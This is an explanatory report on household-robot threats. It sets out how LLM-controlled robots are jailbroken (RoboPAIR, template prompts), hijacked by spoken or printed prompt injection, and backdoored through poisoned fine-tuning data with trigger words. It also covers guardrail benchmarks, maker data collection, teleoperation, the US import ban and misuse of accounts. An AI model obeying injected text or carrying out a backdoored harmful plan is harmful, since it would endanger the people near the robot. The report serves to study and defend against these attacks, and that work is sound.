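*Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known jailbreak experiments on robots. Its program, RoboPAIR, uses one language model to write requests to the model that controls the robot. A second model scores how harmful the answer is, and a third checks whether the robot could carry it out. The first model then revises its request, for up to ten rounds. PAIR, an older program for attacking chatbots, did worse because it often produced text describing a harmful act, or commands the robot didn't have.

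The researchers attacked three systems. Dolphins is an open-source driving model that received video clips and answered with driving plans. The Jackal is a wheeled research robot, which in this study used GPT-4o as its planner. The Unitree Go2 is a robot dog on sale since 2023, whose voice assistant apparently ran on GPT-3.5. The researchers tested each system on seven harmful tasks, five times each. For the two robots, these included colliding with a person, blocking an emergency exit, spying on people and finding a place for a bomb.

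| Kind of request | Dolphins | Jackal | Go2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct order | 5 of 35 | 1 of 35 | 3 of 35 |
| Order with fewer details | 35 of 35 | 32 of 35 | 34 of 35 |
| Fixed template | 33 of 35 | 30 of 35 | 31 of 35 |
| PAIR | 9 of 35 | 5 of 35 | 17 of 35 |
| RoboPAIR | 35 of 35 | 35 of 35 | 35 of 35 |

If the 35 trials were independent, a perfect score would mean a true success rate of at least about 90%. But the trials were five repeats of each of seven tasks, so they are weaker evidence about success on an untested task.

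The second row is more troubling than the last, because orders that left out the harmful purpose worked in 101 of 105 trials without the help of an attack program. Whether walking forward is dangerous depends on who is standing in front of the robot, which may not be clear from the order. Robey and colleagues conclude that such robots are fundamentally unaligned, meaning that their training does not keep them from causing harm even when nobody is attacking. For the same reason, some of the successful attacks sound more dangerous than they were. The Go2 "delivered a bomb" by walking a short distance and sitting down, which is harmless unless the robot is carrying a bomb.

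The researchers got the Go2's AI to switch off the robot's obstacle avoidance, a result that needs no such allowance. The robot dog would then walk into whatever was in its way. The protection failed because the AI it was supposed to restrain could control it.

*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey of such attacks, objects that automated jailbreaks take a lot of computing and require significant access to the target model. This is true of searching for a jailbreak, but using one is much easier. The fixed templates, which required no search, worked in 94 of 105 trials. For the Go2, the researchers prepared the RoboPAIR requests on a computer and read them aloud into Unitree's phone app. An attacker would therefore need a phone connected to the Go2, but could attack a robot that listens to the whole room just by speaking near it.

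The researchers informed the three makers before publishing. Choi reports in *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots* that none of the makers replied to a request for comment.

In June 2026 the Oxford researcher Fazl Barez wrote about the subject for a wider public. His article, *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026), describes robots that refused an order to hit someone but dropped their objections when the request was part of a film script. He calls the research recent but doesn't name the models or give success rates. The article appears to be based on *Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026), which Barez co-wrote. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) attributes the film-script result to earlier research cited in that paper, and the description fits the RoboPAIR study. In that 2024 study, the bomb task on the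 Go2 succeeded in 1 of 5 trials with a direct order and in 5 of 5 with RoboPAIR. Unless further data appear, the 2024 experiment and the 2026 article are best counted as one piece of evidence, and not as a measurement of robots sold in 2026.

Newer models are not necessarily safer in this respect, and an attacker may not need a jailbreak. In the RoboHarm tests described earlier, Claude Fable 5.1 almost never refused four of the five dangerous orders, even though the orders were not disguised.

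Robot dogs and humanoids now sold for homes are in principle vulnerable to these attacks if their assistant can turn free speech into movement, and the Go2 proved vulnerable in practice in 2024. An attacker can ask for hardly anything dangerous from a vacuum whose voice assistant can only start and stop cleaning routines.

### What guardrails achieve

A manufacturer can make the model itself more cautious, through further training or safety rules in its standing instructions, or it can place a separate check around the model, called a guardrail. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, argue that the first approach either requires costly retraining or leaves the model open to carefully optimised attacks. They tested six guardrails in a simulated home, using 300 harmless instructions and 300 dangerous ones disguised with five kinds of jailbreak.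 GPT-4o planned the actions, and tests with another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, gave largely similar results.

| Guardrail | What it checks | Attacks that ended in harm | Its own computing time per harmless task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 47.7% | None |
| AgentSpec | Each action, by fixed rules | 35.6% | Practically 0 s |
| RoboGuard | The plan, by rules that a language model adapts to the scene | 23.9% | 7.6 s |
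| Llama Guard (text only) | The request, with a trained classifier | 20.1% | Under 1 s |
| MADRA | The request, by a debate among several AI agents | 13.4% | 9.7 s |
| RoboSafe | Each action, by rules that a language model writes | 5.8% | 22.8 s |

The sixth guardrail, EMBGuard, is another trained classifier and scored about the same as Llama Guard when it checked only text.

RoboSafe prevented the most harm, but it blocked 91% of the harmless requests. With it, the agent completed only 11% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 65% without a guardrail. RoboSafe also based its checks on the simulator's record of where everything was, whereas a real robot has to rely on its cameras for that.

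Llama Guard wrongly blocked 2.7% of harmless requests. At that rate, a family that made 20 harmless requests a day would have one refused about every other day. A fifth of jailbreaks would still end in harm. Wang and colleagues rank this version first on the average of five measures: two of protection, two of usefulness and one of speed. A maker whose robot handles knives would have good reason to give protection more weight.

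*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) had reported much better results for a guardrail called RoboGuard. In a test on a Jackal robot, RoboGuard lowered the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from 92.3% to under 2.5%. It uses a second language model that never receives the user's words. This model turns the designer's rules and the robot's current map into formal constraints, for example that the robot must not enter the area where a person is standing. Ordinary software then checks the plan against the constraints and replaces it if it violates them.

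Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the resulting plan always satisfies the constraints, but not that the second model wrote the right constraints. Getting them right is probably harder for a robot in a kitchen than for one that mostly drives around and inspects things. In the simulated home, RoboGuard only halved the harm. The two tests differ in too many ways to tell why it did less well there, but a maker that quotes the lower figure for a household robot is using a result from a different kind of robot.

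### Prompt injection by speech, signs and images

A prompt injection can work even when the owner has asked for something harmless. A group called BT6 demonstrated such attacks at the security conference Black Hat USA in August 2026, according to *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* (Antipov, 2026). The group used a Unitree Go2 with two of Google's robot models, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 and 2.0, and reached the AI only through the robot's standard camera and microphone.

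Phrases spoken nearby made the robot behave more aggressively. In another test, a printed QR code got it to seek out a person by their footwear, run up to them and jump. BT6 sorted the failures into three classes. The robot may move in a way that contradicts its task or safety rules, it may treat the attacker as its operator, or it may ignore, delay or reinterpret later commands. An owner would probably mistake the third failure for rebellion, and it means a spoken "stop" may not work after an injection.

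Antipov gives no success rates. The Go2's own assistant ran on a different model in the 2024 study, so BT6 had apparently connected the Gemini models itself. If so, the injection counts as "shown in a laboratory", even though anyone can buy the robot. BT6 also found a skill named attack_people() and a command that turns off obstacle avoidance in the Go2's built-in software. It is unclear from the name what the skill makes the robot do, but a household robot has no obvious need for it.

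Researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz have studied the printed version more systematically. *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (UC Santa Cruz, 2026) reports that text on signs, posters or other objects can take over an autonomous system's decisions. The researchers' method, CHAI, searches for the most effective wording instead of relying on a person's guess, according to the abstract in *Prompt Injection Via Road Signs* (Schneier on Security, 2026). The work mainly concerns robotic vehicles, so it applies to household robots only by analogy.

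To use a sign, an attacker needs a few seconds in front of the camera or a way to get a printed object, such as a parcel label, into the home. An attacker using sound can be further away. In 2017 a Burger King television advert deliberately set off Google's smart speakers in viewers' homes. A broadcast that did the same to robots would be a common-cause event, and the attacker wouldn't need access to the maker's servers. Nobody seems to have reported a prompt injection against a robot in a real home, through either signs or sound.

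The guardrail tests offer little reassurance here, because Wang and colleagues put all their attacks into the instruction itself. A guardrail that checks only the owner's request would pass "tidy the hallway" and miss the poster in the hallway. Adding the camera picture made detection worse in their tests. Llama Guard missed 40% of the attacks when it checked only the text of the request, and 54% when it also received the picture, perhaps because an ordinary room made the request seem harmless. A check on the robot's finished plan or on each action has a better chance of catching an injected order, because it does not depend on how the order got in.

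### The Shanghai demonstration

Attackers can also use words to get into the robot's computer. In late 2025, at the security conference GEEKCON in Shanghai, a Unitree G1 humanoid hit a mannequin over the head after a single spoken command. Activant Capital's *Two Ways to Break a Robot* (2026) reports that a team of security researchers had gained access to the robot's operating system and motors, and that the attack then spread to other robots nearby. Winsome Marketing adds that the attack reached a second robot by short-range radio, without a network connection. An investment firm and a marketing blog are weak sources for technical details, and it remains unclear how much of the attack went through the AI.

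A better-documented attack also targeted Unitree's robots. In *Skynet Starter Kit*, a talk at the 39th Chaos Communication Congress, Qu, Xu and Xiao described using a prompt injection into the robots' AI agent to run their own programs with full administrator rights. The two attacks may be part of the same research, but this is unconfirmed.

This differs from BT6's demonstration in whether the robot's commands pass through the AI. When an injection only misleads the AI, the AI still issues the commands, and a guardrail can inspect them. But once an intruder can run programs on the robot, they can command the motors directly, bypassing the AI and its guardrail. An injection can lead to this direct control when the assistant has permission to run code on the robot. A maker can remove that permission by limiting the assistant to a short list of movements and leaving installation and system settings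 to a different program.

This attack ranks above BT6's on the scale of evidence because the G1 is on sale, although few G1s are in homes. The attacker needs to be within earshot of the robot or have another way to put words into the conversation.

### Backdoors in what the robot has learned

An attacker can plant a backdoor long before the robot reaches a home. In *MuTRAP*, a paper presented at the robotics conference IROS in October 2026, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in language models that plan household tasks. They assumed that the attacker could not change the large model on the central server and could influence only the small add-on that a developer trains to adapt that model to a robot's work, either by supplying the training data or by getting access to the training itself.

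Training adjusts a model until its answers match the examples. In most of the experiments, a tenth of the examples were poisoned, meaning they paired a request containing a rare trigger word with a harmful plan. That would be roughly 500 of the 5,000 examples used. The rest paired normal requests with normal plans. Because the trigger never occurs in a normal request, the model can learn the harmful response without getting worse at its ordinary work.

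Seven language models produced the harmful plan in 97.3% to 100% of cases with the trigger, and behaved as intended in at least 99.4% of cases without it. Five of the models also planned six everyday activities in a simulated home. For all five, average success was slightly higher with the backdoor than without it, for example 70.7% against 68.8% for Llama-2-7B. These small gains mean little, because results for single activities rose and fell a good deal, but a tester who looked at the averages would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor.

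Ordinary tests miss the backdoor because their requests do not contain the trigger. Examining the model on the server does not help either, since nobody has altered it. Guessing the trigger is nearly impossible. The triggers were two tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs.

But a tester might expose the backdoor without guessing a trigger word. In a version with ten triggers, up to 2.5% of words that were not triggers set off the harmful plan by accident. At the 2.5% rate, adding a different random word to each of 100 requests would have about a 92% chance (1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰) of revealing the backdoor, if each try is independent. This is only a calculation from the published rate, and a backdoor with fewer triggers may be harder to expose. Al Nahian and colleagues leave defences to future work, so none has a measured effect against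 their attack.

The researchers also ran a poisoned planner on a real robot, an industrial arm on a wheeled base. Toy fruit, a cutting board, a toy knife and a toy hand lay on the table. When someone asked the robot to serve an apple and added the trigger word, it picked up the knife and carried out a cut on the toy hand. The demonstration showed that a robot can physically carry out a harmful plan from a backdoored model. However, the researchers had planted the backdoor themselves, and the paper doesn't report how many physical trials they ran. The test with a toy knife also provides no information about force, or about whether the robot could have hit a hand that a person was pulling away.

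Press reports overstated the result. Koetsier (2026), in *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario*, reports a near-100% success rate across robot models. That rate is for seven language models that wrote plans, and only one robot, which was not a humanoid, carried out a plan. He also calls the weakness almost impossible to detect, but the paper's tests measured ordinary performance and included no search for backdoors.

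A backdoor of this kind is possible in robots now sold for homes, but no public case is known. The attacker has to influence the training data or the training process, and later get the trigger word to the robot. Most burglars and prank callers could not meet the first condition, but a company that sells training data to robot makers could, as could someone who has broken into such a company. A routine update could then put a backdoor from a single poisoned data set into every robot in a fleet, and owners could not find it by using the robot normally.

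The maker is better placed to catch a backdoor because it can record where each batch of training data came from and test with nonsense words as well as normal requests. In the knife demonstration, the harmful plan was a readable list whose last step was to cut a hand. A simple rule could have rejected that step even if nobody knew about the backdoor. A robot run by a vision-language-action model may not produce such a list, so the check has to come later, on the movement itself.

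## Misuse by people with legitimate access: makers, remote operators, governments and family

An outsider who wants to plant a backdoor must first get access to a robot's training data. A maker's engineer, a remote operator or the owner's husband doesn't have to break in, because the system is designed to give them access. A threat model that lists only faults and hackers will miss these people, since a husband who opens the camera view needs neither a malfunction nor a hack.

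Passwords and encryption don't stop a husband who knows the password or a maker who has the keys. Encryption can also make misuse by the maker harder to notice, because an owner who inspects the robot's traffic can tell that data is leaving but not what it contains.

Access is usually legitimate for a particular purpose. A support worker may need a picture to find out why a robot is stuck, but the same permission lets him look at whoever is in the room. An analyst can write down what each person's access is for and what else it allows. Those other uses belong in the threat model.

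### What makers collect

*Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) found that the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, connected to two outside servers within five seconds of starting up. It then sent a status report every 300 seconds without asking or informing the user.

The G1 encrypts these reports, so for ten minutes on 9 September 2025 the researchers recorded them inside the robot, as its software passed them on for encryption. Each report was about 4.5 kilobytes and listed the state of the battery, the robot's orientation, the torque and temperature of every joint, the load on the computer, and which programs for movement, speech and vision were active.

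Some of this data is useful for safety, since a maker that sees a battery cell heating up could warn the owner before it catches fire. But 288 times a day, the reports also show whether the household is using its robot and how hard the robot is working.

The researchers found that microphone and camera data circulated inside the G1, and that the robot had software for streaming video to a cloud service. Their limited inspection could not confirm that it sends sound or pictures out of the home. The summary of a longer report, *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025), nevertheless lists audio and visual data among what the robot transmits. Unless someone publishes a clearer measurement, a threat model should rate the transmission of status reports as "shown on a product on sale" and the transmission of sound and pictures as "argued only".

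The traffic may have included video, but the measurements do not establish that. A 4.6-kilobyte report every five minutes averages about 120 bits per second, but the researchers measured about 1.03 million bits per second to the main server, over 8,000 times as much. If that rate lasted the whole ten minutes, the total would be 77 megabytes, enough for compressed video. It could also have been a short burst of something harmless, and the paper does not explain the difference. A simple next test would be to cover the camera and check whether the traffic falls.

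The researchers say they told Unitree about their findings before publishing, and the paper records no reply. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues consider the reports a breach of European data-protection law and warn that Chinese law could give the state access to the data. These are their own legal opinions, and the paper cites no court or regulator that agrees. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which makes the AI security tool that the paper recommends. The researchers also call the G1's security architecture the most mature they have seen in a commercial robot, but security against outsiders does not prevent a maker from collecting more data than the owner expects.

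When a robot's maker collects pictures, people may look at them. In December 2022 MIT Technology Review reported that 15 screenshots from iRobot's vacuums had ended up in closed groups on social media. One showed a woman on the toilet, and another a child lying on a hallway floor. Development versions of the Roomba J7 had taken the pictures in 2020. iRobot had sent them to Scale AI, whose contractors label objects in pictures so that software can learn to recognise them. Contractors in Venezuela had then shared the screenshots online.

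iRobot said that it had never sold these robots to the public, that the people who had them at home were employees or paid testers who had signed agreements, and that each robot carried a bright green sticker warning of video recording. Some testers told the magazine a month later that they felt misled about who would see the pictures.

Afterwards iRobot said it would stop working with the company responsible for the leak and take measures to prevent another. But a maker that trains its software this way still needs people to look at pictures of homes. iRobot had shared over 2 million images with Scale AI, and fewer than one in 100,000 are known to have leaked. Even very good discipline among labellers would not reliably prevent a leak that small. The case counts as "used against real households", although the robots were prototypes and the testers had agreed to some recording.

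### Remote operators in home humanoids

A remote operator sees the home live and can move things in it, while a labeller sees a picture some time after the robot took it.

1X sells its humanoid NEO with teleoperation as a standard feature. According to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, NEO is meant to work on its own by default, but the first owners' robots will be able to do only basic chores. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* estimates that tasks longer than 30 seconds are probably too much for it. For a harder job, the owner books a session with a 1X employee in the United States. The employee wears a virtual-reality headset, sees through the robot's two wide-angle cameras at about an adult's eye level, and hears the sound the robot picks up.

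1X says that operators can connect only after the owner books a session and then admits them by voice or through the app. Rings of light at the robot's ears change colour while a person is in control. The company also promises to blur people in the picture and lets owners mark rooms that the robot may not enter. Cooking is blocked at first. Owners can also decline to share data for training.

These limits would prevent a good deal of casual snooping. But SMARTmania points out that blurring faces does not hide letters on the table, and that a robot barred from the bathroom cannot clean it. The owner's consent also does not cover guests or cleaners, who have no say in the booking and may not know what the coloured light means.

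How well 1X's limits protect people depends on whether the robot or a server enforces them. If the robot blurs faces before the picture leaves the house, the blurring protects people from everyone at the company. If a server blurs them, the operator sees the blurred version, but an engineer with access to the server could see the original. Similarly, an employee who controls the server might get around a consent rule that only the server enforces.

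A careful remote operator can still hurt someone. If the picture and the returning command take a total of 0.2 seconds to travel, a robot hand moving at 1 m/s covers 20 cm during the delay, and the operator's reaction time adds to that distance. NEO can lift about 70 kg, according to TecnoAndroid's *Neo, il robot domestico, ecco cosa fa davvero*. In an early press test with a human operator, it took over a minute to fetch a bottle from the fridge and two minutes to fold one garment, and it nearly fell while closing a dishwasher.

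BGR notes that defenders of teleoperation say people already give up privacy when they let in a housekeeper or a plumber. The comparison is reasonable for a single booked session, but a household can see where a plumber is looking, and he does not normally film the visit. 1X also uses recordings of the sessions to help train the AI model that controls NEO. 1X's founder, Bernt Børnich, describes a kind of social contract in which people who buy a NEO in 2026 expect to supply data from their homes. Better training should gradually reduce the need for operators, but the company will still have a reason to collect data.

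1X's Californian factory is now producing robots, and customers outside the United States must wait until at least 2027. Most public information about the sessions comes from 1X's promises and journalists' tests, which are weak evidence of what happens in customers' homes. No case of a NEO operator misusing a session seems to have become public, but this is only slightly reassuring because few robots have been delivered and 1X holds the session records.

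### Governments and the US import ban

Governments have obtained recordings from the makers of other home devices. Amazon told a US senator in July 2022 that it had given police Ring doorbell video 11 times that year without the owners' permission, in what it judged to be emergencies. There seems to be no public case of a government obtaining a household robot's recordings this way, but robot makers' servers hold similar recordings.

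The US government is concerned about foreign states. On 28 July 2026 the telecommunications regulator, the FCC (2026), added all "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that it treats as a national security risk. Equipment on this list cannot receive the authorisation that most electronic devices need for import or sale in the United States. The law required the FCC to act because, the day before, a group of government agencies convened by the White House had sent it a determination that such robots pose an unacceptable risk.

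Mondaq's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices To The Covered List* gives the full definition. It applies to a mobile machine that:

- can move or navigate on the ground;
- works at a distance from a human operator, on commands or in response to its sensors;
- weighs over 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any dock;
- has a sensor that perceives its surroundings, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software for navigation, data collection or remote control.

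The text of the ban does not mention vacuums, but an FCC spokesperson confirmed that it includes them, according to Straight Arrow News' *How Roombas got swept up in a ban on importing robots*. Road vehicles, drones, medical devices, underwater robots and fixed industrial arms are exempt. Techlicious' *The US just banned your next robot vacuum and lawn mower* notes that the exemptions cover pool cleaners but not mowers.

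A robot counts as foreign-produced unless its maker builds it in the United States and American parts make up more than 65% of its total parts cost. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029, according to Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*. The maker's nationality doesn't matter. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* adds that the parts test does not apply to commercially available off-the-shelf products. This exception could greatly weaken the rule for vacuums assembled in the United States, but Matic, the only company known to assemble them there, obtained an exemption instead.

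The ban applies only to new models. The FCC (2026) states in its fact sheet that owners can keep using their robots, shops can keep importing and selling already authorised models, and the rule does not restrict what federal agencies buy. Companies can apply to the Department of War for a "Conditional Approval" until 1 January 2028.

The two main reasons the agencies gave were dependence on foreign supplies and the danger that someone could take control of the robots or use them to spy on Americans. National Law Review lists three cases they cited: the DJI flaw that exposed thousands of vacuums, the UniPwn flaw in Unitree's robots, and an April 2025 report of a possible pre-installed backdoor in foreign-made robot dogs.

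Since then the government has begun making exceptions. According to Steptoe's *FCC Conditional Approvals For Advanced Robots Show A Path Forward For Manufacturers*, the first two came in September 2026 and covered mowers from the Swedish company Husqvarna and warehouse robots from India's ANSCER. Neither expires as long as the company keeps to its plan for manufacturing in the United States and the products pass updated vetting. In October Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026) reported five more, including one for Matic's robotic floor cleaner.

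### What the place of manufacture can and cannot show

Judged as a threat model, the US decision identifies real threats and cites real incidents. Its countermeasure fits only some of them.

| Threat | Does the place of manufacture matter? |
|---|---|
| Someone at the factory adds a hidden part or program | Yes |
| A trade dispute cuts off the supply of robots or parts | Yes |
| A government orders the maker to hand over data or install an update | Partly, but the location of the company, its staff and its servers matters more |
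| The maker's server does not check who owns a robot | No |
| An employee, labeller or remote operator misuses access | No |
| A partner or relative misuses the owner's account | No |

Two of the three cited cases involved flaws that would have existed even if the companies had built the same robots in Ohio with the same software. One was the missing ownership check on DJI's server, and the other was UniPwn, a flaw in the Bluetooth set-up. A trusted factory might have prevented only the third, the suspected backdoor in the robot dogs, and even that depends on who wrote the software.

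The cost test can also miss the parts that matter most for security. If a vacuum's parts cost $200, almost $70 of that can go on foreign parts, which could be enough for the camera, the wireless chip and the main processor. The test also doesn't cover where the software comes from. Sidley notes that foreign design and development no longer count against a robot, although an application for an exemption has to disclose them. An American-built vacuum could therefore run foreign software and send its pictures to a foreign server without falling under the ban.

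Supporters of the ban reply that checking robots one at a time cannot address a government's power over a company. Robert Little, a robotics adviser quoted in *Experts react to FCC limits on U.S. imports* (Demaitre, 2026), says the administration apparently sees a risk beyond any single firm because Beijing has authority over companies operating in China. This is a reasonable concern, since a robot can receive a different program after passing every test. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that the United States acted before foreign robots became as deeply embedded as foreign telecoms equipment once did, and it also welcomes the ban as industrial policy.

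The danger of a hostile update is a good reason to regulate who controls a robot's software and servers. A separate US rule for internet-connected cars comes closer to doing this, because it applies to technology with a link to China or Russia. The robot ban applies to vacuums from Sweden or South Korea in the same way as those from China.

Mehul Nariyawala, the president of Matic, says in The Verge's *The ban on robot vacuums won't make them safer, only worse* that domestic production makes it easier to rule out hidden hardware and hold companies accountable. He stands to gain from a ban on competitors, but both advantages are plausible. Jennifer Pattison Tuohy, who wrote the article, agrees that robot vacuums need more scrutiny, but she would rather have encrypted maps, security audits and clear rules on keeping data, whatever the country of origin. She also asks why, if robot vacuums are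 such a risk, the government left alone the millions already in American homes.

Her colleague Sean Hollister, quoted in Reason's *FCC Bans Foreign-Made Robots, Including Roombas* (2026), writes that the application for an exemption contains no questions about security. Morrison Foerster gives a somewhat more favourable account, in which the Department of War assesses whether the product poses a national security risk and reviews the supply chain and the plans for US manufacturing. Both accounts can be right, because officials can judge risk from a company's ownership and suppliers without examining its software.

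The ban could also make some homes less secure. When the FCC restricted foreign routers in March 2026, the Internet Governance Project (2026) argued that people would keep old, vulnerable routers longer because new ones would cost more. The same could happen with vacuums. Normally, a robot on the Covered List cannot receive a security patch that changes its authorised software. The FCC has suspended this restriction until at least 1 January 2029, but the suspension does not cover hardware changes, such as replacing a faulty chip or adding a separate safety controller to an existing model.

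Georg Stieler, another adviser quoted by Demaitre, accepts that restrictions can reduce exposure but doubts that they create an industry. He says the US still has no competitive mass-market maker of consumer drones after years of restrictions on DJI's drones.

Congress is considering a different approach. The GUARD Act, a bill introduced in June 2026, would have national security agencies review humanoids and robot dogs made in China or other countries (The Washington Times, 2026). AUVSI, a trade association for makers of uncrewed vehicles and robots, supports it. In testimony to a House committee, Robbins (2026) called for risk-based restrictions combined with investment in American industry. Reviewing particular products could at least distinguish well-secured robots from badly secured ones, if the agencies examine the software and the servers. Neither the bill nor the ban would address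 the misuse of family accounts.

### Partners, landlords and carers

*A Stalker's Paradise* (2018), by Diana Freed and colleagues, reports on interviews with 89 people, including survivors of abuse by a partner and professionals who help them. Many abusers needed no technical skill. The researchers call such a person a "UI-bound adversary", a hostile user who logs in properly and works through the normal user interface. A product that allows this will usually pass a security test, because every function works as designed.

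Whoever sets up a household robot usually holds the main account and decides who else may use it. If that person moves out after a separation, they may still be able to see the floor plan, the cleaning history and live video. They could also start the vacuum at three in the morning or speak through it. SMARTmania reports that NEO's owner can also steer the robot through a VR headset from anywhere in the world. An absent partner could then use it to open doors and move belongings.

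The documented cases involve simpler devices. In 2018 a British court jailed a man who had listened to his estranged wife through the wall-mounted tablet that controlled her home's heating and lights. The same year, victims and their helpers told the New York Times that abusers had remotely operated thermostats, lights and door locks. Nobody seems to have counted such cases involving robots. Abuse through a household robot by someone with a legitimate account is therefore "argued only" on the scale of evidence, although the functions it needs are already documented in the robots' manuals.

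Changing the password may not be safe, because the abuser will notice that they have lost the video feed and may react violently. Organisations that help victims therefore often advise making a safety plan before cutting off access. A victim may also be unable to change any settings if the app allows only the person who registered the robot to do so.

A landlord who supplies a robot vacuum with a furnished flat owns the robot and has a right to know whether it works. The app that tells him this may also show him when the tenants are out, how they have arranged their furniture and, on some models, the tenants themselves. The tenants may never have seen the account settings.

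When carers and relatives use a robot, help and misuse can look identical. A daughter who checks whether her father has fallen opens the camera the same way as one who watches him all day. If he has dementia, he may have agreed to the camera and since forgotten that it is there. A voice from the robot could frighten him if he takes it for a stranger in the room. Removing the camera would protect his privacy but might leave him lying on the floor for hours after a fall. A threat model can't settle whether to keep the camera, but it can record who may look, for what reason, and who besides the account holder can find out that they did.

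Children have even less say. Parents consent on their behalf, and a recording can still exist when the child is old enough to object. Energize Lab's profiles of children came from what the children presumably thought were private conversations with a toy. The parent who watches a teenager through a vacuum and the maker that stores a small child's secrets both have valid access, so neither has to deceive the robot.

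### When the maker closes

Makers can also harm customers by withdrawing support for their robots. In December 2024 Embodied, which made an $800 companion robot for children called Moxie, announced that it was closing after an investment fell through. Moxie needed the company's servers to hold a conversation, so parents had to explain to their children why the robot would soon stop talking. Embodied later released software that let technically minded owners run a replacement server at home.

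The vacuum maker Neato stopped trading in 2023, and its parent company, Vorwerk, promised at least five more years of cloud service. In late 2025, Vorwerk announced that it would end the service early. Owners could still start a clean with the button on the robot, but they lost the app, including its schedules and maps. A closure is a common-cause event because every robot in the fleet loses functions at once, even if nobody is at fault.

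iRobot went a third way. After its bankruptcy, its Chinese contract manufacturer, Picea, acquired the Roomba brand, Techlicious reports. The robots keep working and existing models stay on sale. But someone who bought a Roomba from a Massachusetts company now depends on a different owner for updates, and had no vote in the matter. A threat model that names the maker as a trusted party should say what happens to that trust, and to any stored maps and pictures, if somebody else buys the company.

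The chance of such a change is easy to underestimate for a long-lived robot. If, for illustration, a maker has a 5% chance each year of closing or ending its cloud service, the chance of this happening within eight years is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. Losing the service would mostly be an inconvenience for someone whose vacuum has a start button, but an elderly person who relies on a humanoid to bring meals would need other help the same day.

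A robot can also stop receiving security updates while its maker is still in business. If the FCC lets its suspension lapse after 1 January 2029, makers of foreign-produced robots could again face restrictions on patching models already in American homes.

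## How people judge rebellion and hacking, and why the judgements differ

Most people who write or read a threat model already have an opinion on whether a robot is more likely to rebel or be hacked. Surveys show which of the two worries people more, and experiments on threat and blame help explain why.

### What surveys of fear have measured

Hexagon, a Swedish measurement-technology company that introduced its own humanoid robot in 2025, commissioned a survey that autumn. The research firm Vitreous World questioned 9,000 adults in nine countries, according to Compare the Cloud's *UK leads world in robot anxiety*. Food Logistics' *Robot Anxiety Highest Where Robots are Least Visible* reports that their most common worry about the growing use of robots at work was hacking or misuse that puts data and systems at risk (51%), followed by physical malfunction or harm and the loss of jobs (41%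 each). People could evidently choose more than one answer, since these figures add up to 133%.

Food Logistics concludes from the result that machines "going rogue" are not the public's top concern, but none of the three answers mentions a robot that acts deliberately. People who feared a rebellion would probably have chosen "malfunction or harm", the same answer as people who feared a broken arm joint. The hacking answer was about data and systems, so we can learn little from it about people's fear of an intruder moving the robot's arm.

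The question was about workplaces, and people may feel differently about their homes. In the same survey, 63% said they were comfortable with robots in factories and warehouses, but only 46% with robots in the home. Hexagon also links anxiety to unfamiliarity. In Britain, 52% of adults were worried and only 30% had seen or used a robot, while in South Korea only 29% were worried. Hexagon sells robots, so it has an interest in this explanation, and the two countries differ in many other ways. Some British respondents may also have been thinking of chatbots, since 56% of British adults counted AI chatbots as robots.

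Two older British surveys asked about robots more generally. In one, commissioned by the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, and published in 2017, people judged several uses of machine learning. Rodriguez reports in *Self-driving cars or predictive policing* that they worried most about a robot physically harming them by acting on conclusions it had drawn from data. They therefore rated machines close to people, such as household robots and self-driving cars, as very risky. This worry is closer to fear of a wrong decision than to fear of rebellion, because a robot could cause such harm without having aims that conflict with people's.

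In August 2018, the home-robot maker Anki and the consultancy Envisioners commissioned a survey of 2,020 British adults. According to GamesBeat's *Anki survey*, 36% feared that hackers might turn robots against people, and 27% feared that robots could rise up and take over. Dave Coplin, the head of Envisioners, described the second group as people who "believe the world will go full Terminator". But they may fear a takeover without expecting one, just as many airline passengers fear a crash they consider unlikely.

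American pollsters asked about this again in September 2026, after a summer of reports about AI agents exceeding their permissions. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the clearest comparison. When respondents were asked to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and that even more worry that people will use the models to do it.

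| Survey | Harm with a person behind it | Harm without one |
|---|---|---|
| Anki, Britain, 2018 | 36% feared hacked robots | 27% feared that robots would take over |
| Hexagon, nine countries, 2025 | 51% chose hacking or misuse | 41% chose malfunction or harm |
| Quinnipiac, United States, 2026 | 52% were more concerned about people using AI | 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents |

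The order is the same each time, but the sizes of the gaps can't be compared. Quinnipiac asked for a single answer, and its first option covers much more than hacking, including harm by companies and governments entitled to use the AI. It also asked about AI in general, and a person may worry about AI agents on the internet without distrusting their robot vacuum.

Fear of AI acting on its own is still widespread. In a Politico poll of over 2,000 adults, about two thirds saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and 17% were almost certain that it could (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). In another poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the US government to keep AI under human control (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*).

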